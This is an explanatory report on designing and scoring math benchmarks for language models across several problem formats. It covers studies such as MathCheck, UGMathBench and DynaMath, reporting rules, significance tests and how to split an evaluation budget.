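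Marking should depend on mathematical equivalence, not on matching text. The checker in *Concise-9B* (2026) treats "B", "(B)" and the text of option B as the same answer. No set of rules covers every case, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) acknowledges that its rule for MATH misses some equivalent forms. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) tried exact matching first and used a language model to judge the answers that matching could not settle. The language model judged 23% to 37% of the answers, depending on the model tested, so it determined a large part of each score. The order of the top models stayed the same with three different judges.

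The checker also has to be about equally reliable in each format being compared. If it rejects 2% of correct answers to story problems and 7% of correct answers to equations, that alone will create a gap of about 5 points. *EngTrace* (2025) compared its final-answer check with experts' labels on 300 responses and found 93% agreement, and the check both rejected some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. An overall figure like this isn't enough for a suite with several formats, so someone should check a sample from each format by hand.

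*Auditing the Judge* excluded 1,682 of 63,876 records, including responses cut off at the length limit. This is reasonable if responses are cut off equally often in every format. If one format produces much longer answers, excluding the unfinished ones hides the model's failures to finish, and counting them as wrong makes those failures look like mathematical errors. Reporting the share of unfinished responses separately for each format avoids both problems.

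### Three early suites

Zhou and colleagues built MathCheck from 129 GSM8K problems. In one, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white, so 3 bolts in total. A second version rewords the problem, and a third adds golden thread that the tailor decides not to use. The fourth gives the total and asks for the amount of blue fiber. For each version, a model has to solve the problem, judge whether it contains enough information, judge whether a given solution is right, and find the first mistake in a faulty solution. The four tasks and four versions form a grid with 24 questions per problem, and the overall score is the average over the grid.

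In the 2024 results, o1-preview had the highest overall score, 93.2. On solving alone, Llama 3.1 70B led with 95.2 and o1-preview scored 91.3, so which model came first depended on the tasks included. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 79.5 on solving and 28.1 on finding mistakes. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model that really understands a problem should manage all four tasks. But finding a mistake in someone else's work is partly a separate skill, for people as well, so DeepSeek-Math's low score may reflect narrow training more than a failure to understand the problems.

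There is also some evidence that MathCheck measures what it is meant to measure. Its scores correlated more strongly than GSM8K scores with how well models compress mathematics papers (−0.915 versus −0.822, on a measure where lower is better). This evidence is indirect, since compressing papers is not the same as solving problems. In the 2026 audit by Thomas and Thomas, newer models had little room left to improve on the solving task.

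Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *UGMathBench* from 5,062 problems in their university's homework system, which gives students different numbers to prevent cheating. Each problem has three versions with different numbers. "Effective accuracy" is the share of problems that a model solves in all three versions. This is all-forms accuracy applied to new numbers instead of new formats. The best model, o1-mini, averaged 68.0% across the versions and solved 56.3% of the problems in all three.

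Xu and colleagues call the 11.7-point difference the reasoning gap and describe a gap of zero as true reasoning. But a model could have this gap without being sensitive to the numbers. If it always solved 35% of the problems and had an 80% chance of solving each version of another 41%, it would average about 68% and solve about 56% in all three versions.

The raw gap also makes weak models look robust. DeepSeek-MoE-16B had a gap of only 3.9 points, but its average accuracy was 5.8%. Xu and colleagues therefore also report the gap divided by effective accuracy, which is 197% for that model and 21% for o1-mini.

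*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested models that read images as well as text. It used 501 programs, each generating ten variants of a question. Most of the programs draw a new picture for each variant. The paper's "worst-case accuracy" is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all ten variants. The name is confusing because this is again all-forms accuracy, not accuracy on the hardest form. GPT-4o averaged 63.7% across the variants but answered all ten correctly for only 34.7% of the questions.

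To check for the effect of chance, Zou and colleagues repeated 501 of the questions five times, and GPT-4o's answers were 94.1% consistent. This doesn't rule out chance, because a model with a 95% chance of solving each variant would get all ten right only 60% of the time. The researchers found better evidence in the 21.8% of the 501 questions where GPT-4o could solve some variants but consistently failed others, which would account for most of the 29-point gap.

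Some of these failures come from misreading figures rather than from bad mathematics. One question shows the graph of |x − a| and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. For most values of a, GPT-4o wrongly placed the corner at 0, possibly because it misread the graph. Misread figures made up a third of the errors that Zou and colleagues analyzed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Students averaged 77.3%, but they answered only two variants of each question, divided among twenty people, so we don't know how often one person would get all ten variants right.

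*Sci-Rho* (2026) has since applied the same two measures to newer models on other illustrated problems in science and mathematics. GPT-5.4's average accuracy ranged from 72% to 95% across five subjects, and its worst-case accuracy was 10 to 24 points lower. For the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference was 36 to 45 points. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy seems to have narrowed for strong models without disappearing, though the comparison with DynaMath is rough because the questions differ.

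### Which model comes first

Suppose we test two models on a suite that presents each item in three forms: the original wording, a rewording and an unfamiliar notation. Model A scores 90%, 88% and 62% on these forms, and solves 58% of the items in all three. Model B scores 84%, 83% and 82%, and solves 76% of the items in all three.

| Reporting rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead | A use that would justify it |
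|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original form only | 90% | 84% | A | Comparing with older published scores |
| Mean over forms | 80% | 83% | B | Problems arrive equally often in each form |
| Worst form | 62% | 82% | B | Each user keeps to one form, and none should get poor results |
| All-forms accuracy | 58% | 76% | B | Claiming that a model can solve a problem however someone presents it |
| Flip rate (lower is better) | 36% | 10% | B | Predicting whether a success will survive a change of form |
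| Table by format | A leads on two forms | B leads on one | Neither | Choosing a model for a known mix of forms |

The flip rates follow from the other figures. Model A solves 90% of the items in the original form but only 58% in every form, so 32% are items it solves in the original form and fails in at least one variant. Its flip rate is therefore 32/90, or about 36%. Model B's is 8/84, or about 10%. At least 28 of model A's 32 points come from the unfamiliar notation, so its flip rate mostly repeats what the table by format shows.

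The table by format is the most useful of these because readers can apply their own weights. If a user sees the two familiar wordings equally often, model A is better for that user as long as less than about 22% of the problems use the unfamiliar notation. Readers can't see this threshold from the mean. All-forms accuracy and the flip rate also need their baseline from repeated runs.

The choice of scoring rule also affects real results. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, now an old model, scored 80.6% on GSM8K in the original wording, 77.3% on average over all wordings and 82.1% by majority vote. Majority voting would suit a system that rewords each question several times before it answers. Faghih and colleagues count a flip only if the majority vote is wrong, while Thomas and Thomas count any failed rewording, so their flip rates aren't comparable.

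### Testing the differences

If the invented suite has 100 items, model A got 90 right in the original wording and 62 in the unfamiliar notation. McNemar's test, which Thomas and Thomas recommend for comparing two forms, uses only the items that the model got right in one form and wrong in the other. If there are b items of one kind and c of the other, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two forms were equally hard, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Model A solved 58 items in all three forms, so at most 4 items can be right only in the unfamiliar notation and at most 32 only in the original wording. Even with those counts, the statistic is 28²/36, or 21.8, which is strong evidence of a gap. For model B, the counts are at most 8 and 6, and the gap is not significant. With three or more forms, Cochran's Q test can check whether all the forms are equally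 hard.

To show that two models differ, the evaluator has to test the difference between their gaps, which here is 28 − 2, or 26 points. Finding a significant gap for one model and an insignificant one for the other doesn't prove that they differ.

Confidence intervals should treat the item as the unit, because a model's answers to several forms of one item tend to be right or wrong together. A model that scores 80% on 300 independent questions has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the 300 questions are three forms of 100 items, and the model always gets all three forms of an item right or all three wrong, the standard error is 4.0 points. *Concise-9B* uses a bootstrap that randomly resamples whole items 10,000 times and recalculates the difference between two models each time. In a suite with several formats, each resampled item should include all its forms and runs. Intervals based only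 on repeated runs of the same items omit the uncertainty from the choice of items, and Messing advises readers to treat them as lower bounds on the total uncertainty.

Evaluators who want to show that a format makes no difference need more than a statistically insignificant result, because a small suite can easily miss a real gap. *Concise-9B* uses equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a stated margin, such as 2 points.

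A test suite that makes many comparisons needs a correction for false positives. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which is 72 for nine models and eight kinds of rewording. A correction can change the conclusion. When Długosz and colleagues reran GSM-Symbolic, one Gemma model's drop had a p-value of 0.043 before correction and 0.588 after. Corrections also make real effects harder to detect, so it helps to choose a few important comparisons in advance.

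### Dividing a fixed budget

With a budget of T answers, more forms mean fewer items. If the evaluator wants a mean score that holds for other forms of the same kind, the variance formula from generalizability theory gives the best number of forms as

F = √(format variance × T / item variance)

With 1,200 answers, a format variance of 0.0025, an item variance of 0.12 and an interaction variance of 0.04, the best design uses 240 items, each in five forms. Its standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 5.1 for 1,200 items in one form and 3.8 for 100 items in twelve forms each. The variances are rarely known in advance, so Messing recommends a small pilot study to estimate them.

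To measure the gap between two particular forms, the evaluator should instead use only those forms and put as many items as possible in both, so that differences between items cancel out. With the same variances, 600 items in both forms would give the gap a standard error of 1.2 points. Using 600 different items for each form would double the standard error.

When more items are available, adding them usually reduces error more than repeating runs on the same items. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a related problem, in which variance is lowest with one response to each of as many prompts as possible. On MMLU, Messing found that asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that used up the available questions and then added prompts. Repeats are more useful when the aim is only to measure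 performance on a fixed set, such as one year's AIME. The analysis in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) implies that including every item removes the sampling error, and repeats then reduce the remaining noise. Measuring flip rates also requires repeats, whatever the number of items.

### Objections

Cost is the most practical objection to using several formats. Running a suite with five forms doesn't have to cost five times as much, since an evaluator can use a fifth of the items and often get a more accurate mean. Writing the variants and having people check them does add expense, but one set can be used to test many models.

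Faulty variants are a more serious problem, and they distort scores much more under some reporting rules than others. If 3% of the variants are faulty and each item has eight, a perfect model will have a mean accuracy of 97% but an all-forms accuracy of only 78%. Anyone who reports all-forms accuracy therefore needs variants with very few faults, or at least an estimate of the fault rate. Original questions have faults too, but in a benchmark with one form, a 3% fault rate lowers a perfect model's score by only 3 points.

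Critics can also object that the choice of formats is arbitrary, and that choice does affect the results. Between some pairs of the rewording families that Thomas and Thomas tested, the rankings of the models were almost unrelated (a Kendall's τ of 0.06, where 1 means the same order), although the most extreme cases involved small samples. A benchmark with one format makes an equally arbitrary choice and gives readers no way to see its effect. Stating the claim to be tested before choosing formats narrows the options, and reporting scores by format lets readers judge the remaining choices for themselves.

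Developers can train on published variants as well as on original questions. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on data that included one version of some of their test questions. As the share of the test set included in training rose from 5% to 20%, the reasoning gap grew from 3.4 to 4.6 points. Training on a single version therefore seems to widen the gap slightly, and training on all the versions would probably remove this effect. Changing the numbers in a question offers little protection if the templates are public, because a developer can generate the same kind of question. It is safer to keep some items and at least one kind of change private. If training on the public formats also raises scores in a private one, the model has learned something that applies beyond the public formats.

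Finally, many users need only one format, and a model that does well in it is good enough for them. For ordinary rewordings, Faghih and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the original wording remains a sound proxy for a model's overall ability relative to other models. This objection to testing in several formats is weaker when a user's format differs from the benchmark's. In the invented example, model A scores 90% on the original form and model B scores 84%, but in the unfamiliar notation A scores 62% and B scores 82%. Someone who works in that notation and sees only the original-form scores would choose A, although B would solve more of their problems.
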